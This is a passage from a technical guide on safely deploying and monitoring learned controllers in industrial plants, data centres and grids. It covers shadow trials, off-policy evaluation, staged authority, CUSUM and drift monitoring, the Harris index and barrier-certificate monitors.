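The program took over on 5 December. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) lists problems that ERCOT fixed afterwards. Staff required the program to get closer to the best solution before stopping, changed the solver model and dealt with data missing from reports. These look like routine corrections, but they were still needed after seven months of preparation.

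A learned scheduler could follow the same sequence, but its disagreements would be harder to review because engineers can't trace a neural network's choice to particular prices and constraints.

### Why a shadow log can hide instability

Suppose that a room's temperature deviates from its setpoint and that each unit of correction removes one degree by the next step:

next deviation = present deviation − correction

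The baseline corrects half of any deviation, so one of 0.1 degrees shrinks to 0.05. The new controller overreacts, correcting by 2.2 times the deviation. In shadow mode, it proposes a correction of 0.22 degrees when the baseline applies 0.05. The difference is only 0.17 degrees, which a reviewer might ignore.

But with the new controller in charge, each deviation is −1.2 times the previous one. The 0.1-degree deviation becomes −0.12, then 0.144, and after 20 five-minute steps (100 minutes) the room is 3.8 degrees from its setpoint.

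An engineer who knew the room's response could calculate this from the log. The calculation is harder for a neural network because its ratio of correction to deviation can change with conditions. The network might respond well to a deviation of 0.1 degrees but overreact to one of 2 degrees, and the log may contain no deviations that large because the baseline prevents them.

Shadow mode can also make a good controller look faulty. Suppose the live controller holds a room at 23 °C while the new one aims for 24 °C and uses integral action, which responds to the sum of past gaps between the target and actual temperatures. The new controller's commands have no effect, so the gap never closes, and the growing sum drives its proposed command to the limit, a problem called windup. Engineers can reset the sum at each step to match the live controller, but then the trial no longer tests the new controller's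 integral action.

These problems mostly don't affect a forecaster, because it receives nearly the same inputs in shadow mode as it would in use. Engineers learn least from shadow mode about controllers that strongly affect their own next readings, such as one that sets the temperatures and flows of a chiller plant.

Engineers can test such a controller in a simulator first, but a good simulator doesn't guarantee good live performance. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals were within about 5 per cent of the measured values for gas and about 6 per cent for electricity. The trained controller kept the real network stable but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

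### Estimating the result from the baseline's records

*Off-policy evaluation* tries to calculate how well a new controller would have done from records made under the old one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the method is "off-policy" because the data come from a different policy. The usual approach, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new controller would have been likely to produce. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the weight of a run of H steps as

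w = ∏ₜ₌₁ᴴ πₑ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

- sₜ is the state of the plant at step t, and aₜ is the action that the records show.
- πₑ(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the new controller would choose that action in that state.
- π_b(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the baseline would choose it.
- ∏ means that the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together.

Analysts multiply each run's result by its weight and average over all the runs.

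The method works well for a single step. Suppose the baseline chooses warm or cold water at random, half the time each, and a run uses 80 units of energy with warm water and 100 with cold. A new controller would choose warm water 80 per cent of the time. Runs with warm water get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and runs with cold water get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 84 units, which is what the new controller would use on average.

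Longer runs are the difficulty. If the new controller always makes the same choice in the same state, πₑ is 1 for that choice and 0 for every other. One mismatch therefore reduces the weight of the whole run to zero. Suppose the baseline has a 95 per cent chance of matching the new controller at each step. The chance that it matches for 100 steps in a row is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

At five-minute steps, 100 steps take a little over eight hours. Of 1,000 runs that long, only about six would count, each with a weight of about 169. About one in 2.6 million full-day runs, of 288 steps each, would count. Even with 99 per cent agreement per step, only about one day in 18 would match throughout. The 2022 paper notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

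Most industrial baselines cause a more basic problem because they don't choose at random. A fixed rule that disagrees with the new controller in some state will disagree every time that state occurs, so the records contain no example of the new controller's choice there. An analyst who used only the runs that match throughout would be using only runs in which both controllers would have done the same thing, and would conclude that the new controller performs just as well as the baseline, however good or bad its other choices are.

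Statisticians have found ways to reduce the problem with long runs. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) compares how often each controller would bring the plant into each state, instead of multiplying the ratios over time. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that under certain conditions this approach makes the variance grow much more slowly than exponentially. But reweighting still can't supply results for actions that nobody tried, and analysts have to estimate how often the new controller would visit each state, which is hard when they don't know exactly how the plant responds.

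The method is most useful for decisions that operators make rarely and whose effects fade quickly. If staff chose one of two water temperatures at random each morning, and the building kept no heat overnight, 90 days would provide 90 separate one-step runs. But staff would then be experimenting on the live plant, which is close to running an alternating trial.

### How long a trial would have to last

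A longer shadow trial covers more conditions, but rare events require far more time than most projects have. If an event comes at random about once in two years, the chance that a 90-day trial misses it is

e^(−90/730) ≈ 0.88

Ninety days without a failure are also weaker evidence of ordinary reliability than they seem. If failures on different days are independent, the 3/n limit from the emergency tests applies to days too. Engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the controller fails on fewer than about 3.3 per cent of days, or about one day a month. For short trials 3/n is too high, so the table uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

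| Length of trial | Chance of missing a once-in-two-years event | Highest daily failure rate consistent with no failures | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 98% | 19% | 70 |
| 90 days | 88% | 3.3% | 12 |
| 1 year | 61% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 6 years | 5% | 0.14% | 0.5 |

The table's figures are optimistic in several ways. Days in the same season resemble each other, so 90 summer days provide little evidence about how a controller handles frost. The frozen controller in Naug and colleagues' university building saved cooling energy but wasted heat in winter, so it could have passed a summer trial.

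In shadow mode, reviewers can also record a failure only when they recognise a command as wrong, so the unstable controller in the example above could have gone 90 days without a recorded failure.

If engineers retrain the controller every week during the trial, no version accumulates more than seven days of evidence, and seven days without a failure are consistent with a daily failure rate of up to 35 per cent. Successive versions are usually similar, so earlier weeks still provide some evidence about the current one, but how much depends on how far each retraining changes the controller's behaviour.

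Engineers can partly make up for a short trial by replaying recorded data from past heatwaves, storms and sensor faults. The replay shows which commands the controller would give at the start of an unusual event. Once the controller gives a command that differs from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows how the plant would have behaved under its control.

### Advice, limited authority and full authority

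Because a shadow trial can't test how the plant responds to the controller's actions, engineers have to let the controller act at some point. They can start by having operators carry out its advice, then give it control within narrow limits, and finally extend that control to the plant's full normal range. Alarms and emergency systems should remain independent of the controller throughout.

In 2022, a learned controller ran a Japanese distillation column, now owned by ENEOS Materials, for 35 days. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa, describes how the company introduced the controller. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Engineers trained the controller in a simulator, then trained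 it further if they couldn't explain its behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear.

For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. It made one recommendation every 15 minutes, which gave operators about 17,000 chances to compare its recommendations with their own decisions. The controller then ran the column directly for 35 days, within rule-based limits and with operators able to switch it off. Operators never had to take over, and all the product met specification.

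Thirty-five days without a failure would, on their own, be consistent with a controller that fails on up to 8 per cent of days. ENEOS says the controller has now run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. That lowers the figure to about 0.2 per cent, provided that the controller stayed much the same and staff would have noticed a failure. The company also reports about 40 per cent less steam use than under manual control, which is an easier baseline to beat than a conventional automatic controller.

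During the advice period, the plant responds to the controller's recommendations only when operators accept them. If operators reject the worst ones, the results will be better than the controller would achieve alone. They may also reject good ones. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says operators are obliged to switch off a system whose actions they can't explain. Engineers should therefore log which recommendations operators reject and why, rather than count only the accepted ones.

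Some grid tools may reasonably remain advisory. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. It offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and operators keep full control. PJM tested a method for choosing which customers to disconnect when several lines are in danger at once. The tests succeeded, but *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators would still have to verify each plan before issuing it. PJM would need such plans so rarely that it could not build a long live record, and checking them would add little to operators' work.

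Engineers can limit a controller's authority to part of a plant. Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco introduced learned controllers at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia in three phases, adding sections until the controllers ran the core process for removing acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but says these results are initial and a detailed evaluation is still under way. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a similar approach for liquid cooling in data centres, with tests on a physical rig and a shadow trial before the controller takes over a non-critical part of the system.

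Engineers can also limit the conditions under which a learned controller runs. In the research factory's heating network, the old rules take over if the temperature in the middle of a storage tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. The engineers also allowed only a few fixed settings for each machine, which made operation more stable but ruled out some settings that might have worked better. As with other protective layers, staff should count how often the old rules take over.

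Skipping the early steps can make staff trust the controller less. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) describes a climate-control platform used in more than 30 greenhouses and similar facilities, and reports more resistance and manual overrides at sites that tried to go straight to autonomous control. This is the developers' own observation, and the sites may have differed in other ways.

It helps to decide the conditions for each increase in authority before seeing the results. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a statistical test that approves a learned controller, rejects it or abstains, in which case the conventional controller stays in charge. On papermaking and chemical-plant benchmarks, the test had a false-approval rate of 4.4 per cent. It requires a validated simulator, and its guarantees don't yet extend to plants where conditions at each moment depend strongly on those just before, as they do in most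 plants. Authority should also be able to decrease. Ali and colleagues plan to include automatic demotion in the live pilot of their hotel controller.

### Google's data-centre cooling system

Google's best-known learned controller, built with DeepMind in 2016, began by recommending cooling settings that data-centre operators checked and applied themselves. Google reported a 40 per cent reduction in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility.

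Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* why Google moved from AI recommendations to direct AI control. Operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018 the AI was sending its choices to the cooling plants of several data centres every five minutes.

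Google added eight safeguards:

| When it applies | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The system discards actions in which it has low confidence |
| | The system checks each action against the operators' safety limits, and the local controls check it again |
| During operation | Software continuously monitors for breaches of the safety limits |
| | The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication |
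| After a problem | The plant automatically switches to a neutral state |
| | The transfer is smooth, to avoid sudden changes |
| | Conventional rules are ready as a backup |
| | Operators can override the AI at any time |

Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for safety. These measures protect the plant from bad actions, but they would not reveal a system that stayed within its limits while its savings disappeared. Google therefore tracked the energy used per unit of cooling as well.

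By that measure, performance was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30 per cent better nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional data. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so weather and equipment changes could have contributed. Savings were much smaller in the later trials with Trane, which alternated the controllers daily, but those trials were in commercial buildings, where demand is less steady than in a data centre.

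Rawat does not count Google's system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, though reports often describe it that way, unless a public primary source shows that it wasn't a form of predictive control. The distinction matters little for staged authority, since either kind of controller can choose settings whose effects nobody has observed.

### Keeping the old controller in shadow

Once the learned controller is in charge, engineers can run the retired baseline in shadow instead. The software sends live readings to the baseline, blocks its commands and logs them beside the AI's real ones.

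The baseline's formula stays the same, so it provides a fixed reference. If the two controllers usually differ by 5 per cent in mild weather and the gap grows to 20 per cent after a retraining, engineers know that the update changed the AI's behaviour. If the gap grows without an update, they can look for a faulty input or a change in the plant. Running the two side by side also shows whether the baseline still receives valid data, which staff need to know before handing control to it. It won't reveal a bias in a thermometer that both controllers read.

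Comparing decisions can also expose mistakes in the AI's constraints. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their learned controller's decisions with those produced by Trane's rules. Several times they found that the rules had led to an action that the AI would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

In shadow mode, the baseline responds to a plant that the AI has already changed, so the total of its blocked commands is not what it would have done in control. Suppose a building needs 100 units of cooling a day. The AI supplies 60 at night, when electricity is cheap, and 40 during the day. In control, the baseline would supply all 100 during the day. In shadow mode, it calls for nothing at night because the building is empty, and only 40 units during the day because the building is already cool. Someone adding up the logged commands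 would conclude that the baseline needs 60 per cent less cooling than the AI, when both need the same amount.

A proportional baseline's command is C(r − y), so if the AI holds the output y exactly at the setpoint r, the baseline's command in shadow mode is zero. In the earlier example with a disturbance of 10 degrees, the baseline would have needed a command of −9.8 if it had been controlling the plant. As the AI's control improves, the baseline appears to have less work to do.

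Each blocked command does correctly show what the baseline would do next if it took over at that moment. That is enough when the command hardly affects later readings. Suppose a learned controller replaced the droop rule in a battery like Hornsdale's. At 49.80 Hz, the rule in shadow would call for 5.9 MW. A response that size from one battery barely changes the frequency of a large grid, so the frequency would have been nearly the same if the rule had been controlling the battery. If the learned controller supplied only 2.7 MW, the battery's owner could treat the missing 3.2 MW as a real shortfall.

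## Statistical monitoring of a running controller

The gap between a learned controller's commands and those of a baseline running in shadow changes from hour to hour with the weather, the load and sensor noise. Someone has to decide when the gap is large enough to justify an inspection, but staff have too many controllers to judge this from charts. Around 2000, Desborough and Miller estimated in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that there were about three million controllers in continuous process plants and ten thousand control engineers, or 300 controllers for each engineer. Software therefore has to do most of the monitoring, which requires a signal that changes when the controller or plant gets worse and a rule for raising an alarm.

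### The cumulative-sum test

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single reading is far from normal. It is slow to detect a small, lasting change, because each reading still looks ordinary. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead:

S = max(0, S + x − μ − k)

Here x is the newest reading, μ is its normal average and k is an allowance that the software subtracts each time. The software raises an alarm when the running total S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't go below zero, a long run of good readings doesn't offset later bad ones.

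Engineers usually measure these quantities in standard deviations, the typical size of the readings' random variation. Suppose k = 0.5 and S starts at 0. After four readings that are 0.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 above normal, S is 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2 in turn. If the true average has moved up by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches h = 5 after about ten readings.

Tables from the statistics company SAS give the exact averages. The table below compares them with those for a rule that raises an alarm when any single reading is more than three standard deviations above normal.

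| Lasting rise in the average | Readings until CUSUM alarm | Readings until single-reading alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 931 | 741 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 | 161 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects a rise of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the single-reading rule, with fewer false alarms. The single-reading rule detects large jumps slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both. Engineers who also want to detect decreases add a second sum, and the two sums together give a false alarm about once in 465 readings.

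The constants are easy to choose. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, explains that setting k to half the shift you want to catch gives the shortest average delay for a given false-alarm rate. Raising h from 5 to 6 cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds, to one in 2,553 readings, and adds only two readings to the delay.

Even so, false alarms add up in a large plant. If software applied the one-sided test with h = 5 to 1,000 signals every five minutes, it would produce about one false alarm every five minutes. If it tested daily averages instead, it would produce about one a day but take ten days to detect the same shift.

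### Correlated readings

These figures apply to independent readings, where a high reading doesn't make the next one more likely to be high. In a control loop it usually does. A room that is half a degree too warm now will probably still be too warm in five minutes.

If a sensor's value changes every ten minutes but the software records it every minute, each independent value appears ten times. A single value one standard deviation above normal then adds 0.5 ten times, taking S from 0 to 5. About 16 per cent of healthy values are at least that high, so the test would give a false alarm at least once every 63 readings on average, instead of once every 931.

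More typically, each reading keeps a share φ of the previous reading's deviation and adds some new randomness. For estimating an average, n such readings are worth only about

n × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.9, the 288 five-minute readings in a day are worth about 15.

Engineers can use readings taken further apart. If φ is 0.9 for readings five minutes apart, it is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08, for readings two hours apart. The standard figures then nearly apply, but ten readings take 20 hours.

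They can also fit a formula that predicts each reading from the one before and run the test on the prediction errors, which are close to independent. This preserves the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal. If the average rises by one standard deviation when φ is 0.9, the first error is large, but the formula then predicts most of the rise, so later errors shift by only about 0.23 of their own standard deviation. SAS's tables give a delay of 142 readings for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 10.4 for a shift of 1.

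The most dependable way to set h is to run the test on a long record from the healthy plant and raise h until false alarms are rare enough. But an owner needs several years of healthy records to check that false alarms come only about once a year, and a plant that retrains its controller every few months won't have that many for any one version.

### Watching the inputs

An *input-drift detector* compares the data reaching a learned controller with its training data. It can warn before the controller acts on unfamiliar data, sometimes after a single reading. It is good at finding dead sensors, changed measurement units and weather outside the training data.

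A detector that checks each input separately will miss unusual combinations. Suppose outdoor temperature and cooling load normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If z₁ and z₂ are their distances from average in standard deviations, engineers can measure how unusual a pair is with the squared *Mahalanobis distance*:

T² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

When temperature and load are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, T² is 2.4. When temperature is 1.5 above and load is 1.5 below, T² is 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself. If the data follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of pairs of readings from a healthy system have a T² below 6.

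Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications on monitoring. They explain that the correct answers are often unavailable while a model is running, so engineers track drift in the data instead of accuracy. This can cause false alarms, because inputs can change in ways that don't matter to the controller. It can also lead to missed problems when the right response changes while the inputs look normal, which specialists call *concept drift*, as happened during the French lockdown.

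Seasons make the comparison harder. A detector that compares each month with the previous one will raise an alarm every autumn. If it compares January with a full year of training data, it may miss a faulty outdoor thermometer that reads 25 °C, because the training data include July. Comparing January with previous Januaries avoids both problems, if the records go back far enough.

### Watching the predictions

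Engineers can soon check the predictions of a model in a control loop against measurements from the plant, which is an advantage over many other learned models. They can check a five-minute temperature forecast after five minutes and a day-ahead demand forecast the next day. Running CUSUM on the prediction errors detects concept drift and equipment wear that an input-drift detector would miss.

Small prediction errors don't prove that the model is useful for control. In the DeepMind and Trane trial, early networks predicted energy use well without using the settings they were supposed to choose. A prediction error tests the model only on the action the controller took, not on the alternatives it rejected. Some learned controllers convert readings directly into commands, so they make no predictions to check.

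Engineers can monitor a running controller by training several networks for the same task and comparing their outputs. The networks in this *ensemble* should agree in familiar conditions because they learned from similar examples. In unfamiliar conditions, the training data doesn't force them to agree, so a wide spread suggests that the controller's output is unreliable. This method can warn engineers before the controller acts, without anyone knowing the correct output.

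The spread of an ensemble's predictions shows only the errors that differ between members. If ten networks predict a load between 99 and 101 units and the true load is 120, the ensemble looks confident even though every member is wrong. This can easily happen when every member uses the same faulty sensor, or when the same event is missing from all their training data.

In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) added a constant error of 0.1 to the sensor that measures the angle of one leg on a simulated four-legged robot. Every ensemble they tested lost the ability to walk. The networks then kept learning, using the ensemble's combined output as the correct answer. Ensembles whose members each received a different random 50 or 70 per cent of the sensor readings recovered almost fully over 100 practice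 runs. An ensemble whose members all received every reading never recovered, because the combined output it was learning from was wrong too.

If each of five members has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a given sensor, the chance that all five depend on it is only about 3 per cent. Hiding sensors from some members therefore makes a shared failure much less likely, but it was not enough by itself, because the robots stayed still until learning was switched on. Lemmel and colleagues have not yet tested the method with several faulty sensors at once or on a physical robot.

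Hiding sensors also doesn't help with an event that is absent from every member's training data. A grid model trained only on intact networks will probably be wrong about a disconnected line, however many copies engineers train. For such events, the ensemble needs a different kind of member, such as a physical formula or the baseline controller running in shadow.

### Watching the commands

A loss of headroom shows up in a controller's commands, often long before the output changes. CUSUM can detect the loss even sooner. In the example of the fouled heat exchanger, the valve opening needed on an ordinary day rises from 50 per cent by about one percentage point a month at first. Suppose that after correcting for load, the daily average opening still varies randomly by three points, independently from day to day. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM would typically reach its threshold within about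 11 weeks, compared with about eight months for Kelly and Bushby's fixed threshold.

Industry already uses simpler measures. Chemical Processing's *How Does Your Control System Measure Up?* recommends tracking how much of the time a loop is fully in service, how far its valve travels and whether it oscillates. *Automated PID Performance Monitoring for CERN Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes software that calculates performance figures for the cooling and ventilation loops at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory, and displays them on dashboards. *PID*, the standard formula for industrial control, combines the dairy's two terms with an optional third that responds to how fast the gap is changing.

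The commands alone don't show why they changed. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team tightened the seals on leaking valves. Weeks later, operators complained that the valves had become sluggish, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the seals again. A record of maintenance work kept alongside the valve data would have shown both groups what was happening.

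Watching commands works less well under light loads, as the biased sensor in Iowa showed. Retraining a learned controller adds another difficulty, because the new version may use the valves differently for good reasons. Engineers then need to record a new reference for its commands, again on healthy equipment.

### The Harris index

The last place to look is the result: how closely the loop holds its setpoint and at what cost. A large deviation may mean a poor controller or just a difficult day. In 1989 Thomas Harris, a chemical engineer, published a way to separate the two:

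Harris index = best achievable output variance / actual output variance

Variance is the average squared deviation. An index of 1 means no feedback controller could hold the output steadier, and an index near 0 means a better one could remove almost all the variation.

The best achievable variance isn't zero, because a valve's movement takes time to affect the output. Suppose a plant takes a reading every minute, and a command has no effect until two minutes later. A disturbance raises the temperature by 1 degree and, one minute later, 0.8 degrees remain. No feedback controller can change those two numbers. The controller determines only what follows:

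| | Deviation in each minute | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable part | 1, 0.8 | 1.64 |
| Well-tuned loop | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.20 |
| Sluggish loop | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.68 |

If independent disturbances arrive every minute, the output's variance is proportional to the sum of squares. The index is 1.64/2.20 = 0.75 for the well-tuned loop and 1.64/3.68 = 0.45 for the sluggish one. Doubling the size of the disturbances would multiply both variances in the ratio by four, so a day of larger disturbances wouldn't lower a controller's index.

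The unavoidable part is the same under any feedback controller, so software can estimate it from ordinary operating records if the delay is known. Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, credit the index's practical success to this, since nobody has to disturb the plant with an experiment. But the delay is often unknown for the thousands of loops in a plant, and according to Chemical Processing, the index works fairly well mainly on fast loops where the delay estimate is good.

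Harris and Seppala list other limitations of the index. A controller that achieved the lowest possible variance might move its valve too violently. A loop can score 1 and still vary too much for the product, so the owner has to change the process rather than the controller. When the valve reaches its limit, the usual calculation no longer describes the loop. A fouled exchanger could therefore have little effect on the index while the valve can still open further, then make the index unreliable once the valve is fully open.

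The index is also a poor measure for some learned controllers. A controller that saves energy by letting room temperatures drift between 21 and 24 °C would score poorly even though it does what its owner wants. Similarly, Desborough and Miller say that minimum variance has "virtually no relevance" for predictive controllers that push a plant towards its most profitable limits.

### How well industrial loops perform

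Desborough and Miller's survey of Honeywell's data from 26,000 PID controllers combined a minimum-variance benchmark like Harris's with a measure of oscillation. It rated 16 per cent of the controllers excellent, 16 per cent acceptable, 22 per cent fair and 10 per cent poor. The other 36 per cent were not really controlling anything, because operators had switched them to manual or their output was stuck at a limit for more than 30 per cent of the record. In some cases there was a good reason for this, such as a valve that the plant used only during start-up.

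The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring* (2019) gives a similar figure, citing studies in which about 40 per cent of industrial loops performed satisfactorily or better. *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* (Rice, 2026) describes data from tens of thousands of loops in nearly 200 plants. It reports that loops staff thought were healthy were often saturated, in the wrong mode or failing to follow their targets, but it gives no percentages. Honeywell and Control Station, Rice's company, sell products for improving loops, so they benefit from reports of poor performance.

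These results matter to owners of learned controllers because many such controllers choose setpoints for conventional loops. If an operator has switched a loop to manual, the learned controller's choice has no effect on it. Desborough and Miller also report that as many as 30 per cent of predictive controllers were inoperative, and that a similar number were effectively inoperative because operators had set such tight limits on them. An owner who checked only whether the software was running would have counted the second group as working.

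Monitoring software has been available throughout this period, so a lack of methods is probably not the main problem. Bauer, Horch and colleagues surveyed users of this software in *The current state of control loop performance monitoring* (2016) because it was unclear which methods succeeded in industry. They point to organisational problems and poor access to data as possible obstacles.

### A district-heating controller that adapts when performance drops

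In *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) use closed-loop performance to decide when a controller needs to change. They simulated a heating network with five consumers. Every five minutes, a predictive controller chose the temperature of the water leaving the heating station, using a neural network to predict the next six hours.

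The monitor calculates the average and variance of efficiency, cost, violations of operating limits, and heat demand over the latest 12 hours. It then uses the T² statistic to measure how far these eight numbers are from their values during 35 days of acceptable operation. If the numbers followed a bell curve, T² would stay below the threshold of 15.51 in about 95 per cent of acceptable periods. They don't quite follow one, so Mallick and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic.

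Each test introduced a change after three days. If T² then stayed too high for another three days, the software began using reinforcement learning to adjust extra terms in the controller's cost function and limits. If that failed, it refitted the neural network to new data.

| Change | What restored acceptable performance |
|---|---|
| Water left the station 1 °C cooler than the controller requested | Adjusting the extra terms |
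| Demand moved slightly outside the training data | Adjusting the extra terms |
| Demand moved far outside the training data | Refitting the neural network |

In the two milder cases, T² was consistently below the threshold again after eight days. The controller had become more cautious, so it broke fewer operating limits but lost a little efficiency. Adapting only after an alarm also avoids the needless changes and forgetting that continuous learning can cause.

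Monitoring a controller by its results delays detection. The monitor needs 12 hours of data for each calculation, and the software waited three more days to rule out a temporary disturbance. That delay may be acceptable for a heating network but would be far too long for controlling grid frequency. The three tests also don't show how often the alarm would sound in a year without faults.

In the first test, the missing degree represented an equipment problem, such as an unexpected heat loss. When the software adapted, the alarm stopped, but the water was still leaving the station 1 °C too cool. Retraining can hide a problem in the same way. The software should therefore send maintenance staff a report every time it adapts.

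### A safety monitor that allows constant checking

Some controllers come with a mathematical argument that they will probably stay safe. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the system's state, such as its temperatures or positions, that has three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region.
- B does not rise, on average, from one step to the next.

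If all three hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value of B. A system that starts where B is 0.05 has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe.

Engineers can train a neural network to serve as B. The third property may then fail in conditions that the training data missed, or after the system changes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test this property while the controller is running.

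Their test is *anytime-valid*, so the software can check for an alarm after every reading, and stop at any time, without pushing the chance of a false alarm above a limit set in advance. Ordinary tests don't allow this. Running 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

The calculation resembles a gambler who repeatedly bets that B will rise. The gambler's money, M, starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

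1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the software chooses from earlier readings. With λ = 2, a rise of 0.05 in B multiplies M by 1.1, and a fall of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. If B really doesn't rise on average, no way of choosing the bets can make M grow on average, and the chance that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. When M does reach 20, the software raises an alarm. Unlike the standard CUSUM figures, this guarantee doesn't require independent readings.

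In simulations with valid certificates and a limit of 5 per cent, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting point was 0.9 per cent. Cao and colleagues also tested an invalid certificate, with a stricter threshold early in each run. The monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, and stopping at the alarm reduced the share of runs that left the safe region from 43 to 23 per cent.

They then applied the monitor to a learned controller for a robot arm and introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When alarms stopped the arm, this fell to 19. Stopping did not help the arm complete its task, which it did in only 10 runs with the monitor and 12 without it.

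To get that result, the team lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 per cent. No fault-free run triggered an alarm. Nineteen faulty runs left the safe area, compared with 40 under the standard threshold. In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, too fast for any evidence to build up.

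The guarantee applies to one run at a time, so a power station or cooling plant, which may run for months, would need a different arrangement. If its owner restarted the test every day with a 5 per cent limit on the chance of a false alarm, the plant could have an average of up to 18 false alarms a year. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5 per cent would mean raising the threshold from 20 to 7,300, which would delay real alarms. The owner would also need a barrier certificate. Because the monitor tests the certificate rather than the distance to danger, a plant could approach an unsafe state without an alarm.

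### Monitoring the monitor

A monitor is a standby function, so it can fail without anyone noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003. A test alarm would have exposed that failure, and a *heartbeat* works in a similar way. The monitor sends a short signal, perhaps every minute, and a separate device sounds a warning if the signal stops arriving. The device should have its own power supply and should not run on the same computer as the monitor, or one fault could disable both.

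If one part of the program sends the heartbeat while another part does the calculations, the heartbeat can continue after the calculations have frozen. It is safer to send it only when a calculation finishes, and to include the time of the newest sensor reading so that the receiving device can also detect a monitor that is still running but processing old data.

Engineers can test whether the monitor would recognise a fault, which a heartbeat doesn't show, by adding an artificial error to a copy of the sensor data that goes to the monitor but not to the controller. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an added error of one standard deviation should trigger a CUSUM alarm after about ten independent readings. If 30 readings pass without an alarm, someone should investigate. The test should continue until the alarm reaches the person who would have to respond, because a disconnected display would also leave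 a fault unnoticed.

This is a proof test, and the same formula applies. If a monitor fails silently once in ten years on average, yearly tests leave a 5 per cent chance that it is not working when a fault occurs. Weekly tests reduce that to about 0.1 per cent, if they can reveal every kind of failure. Engineers should vary the injected faults, since a monitor that detects a sudden jump may still miss a slow drift. The software should also remove the artificial error automatically and confirm that it is gone, because at Bayswater and Buncefield staff left equipment disabled after a test.

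The device that receives the heartbeat can also fail, so it is usually made very simple and designed to make its failure obvious. For example, a relay can hold a warning lamp off only while the relay has power and receives the signal, so losing either turns the lamp on. The lamp needs a separate power supply and an occasional test.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

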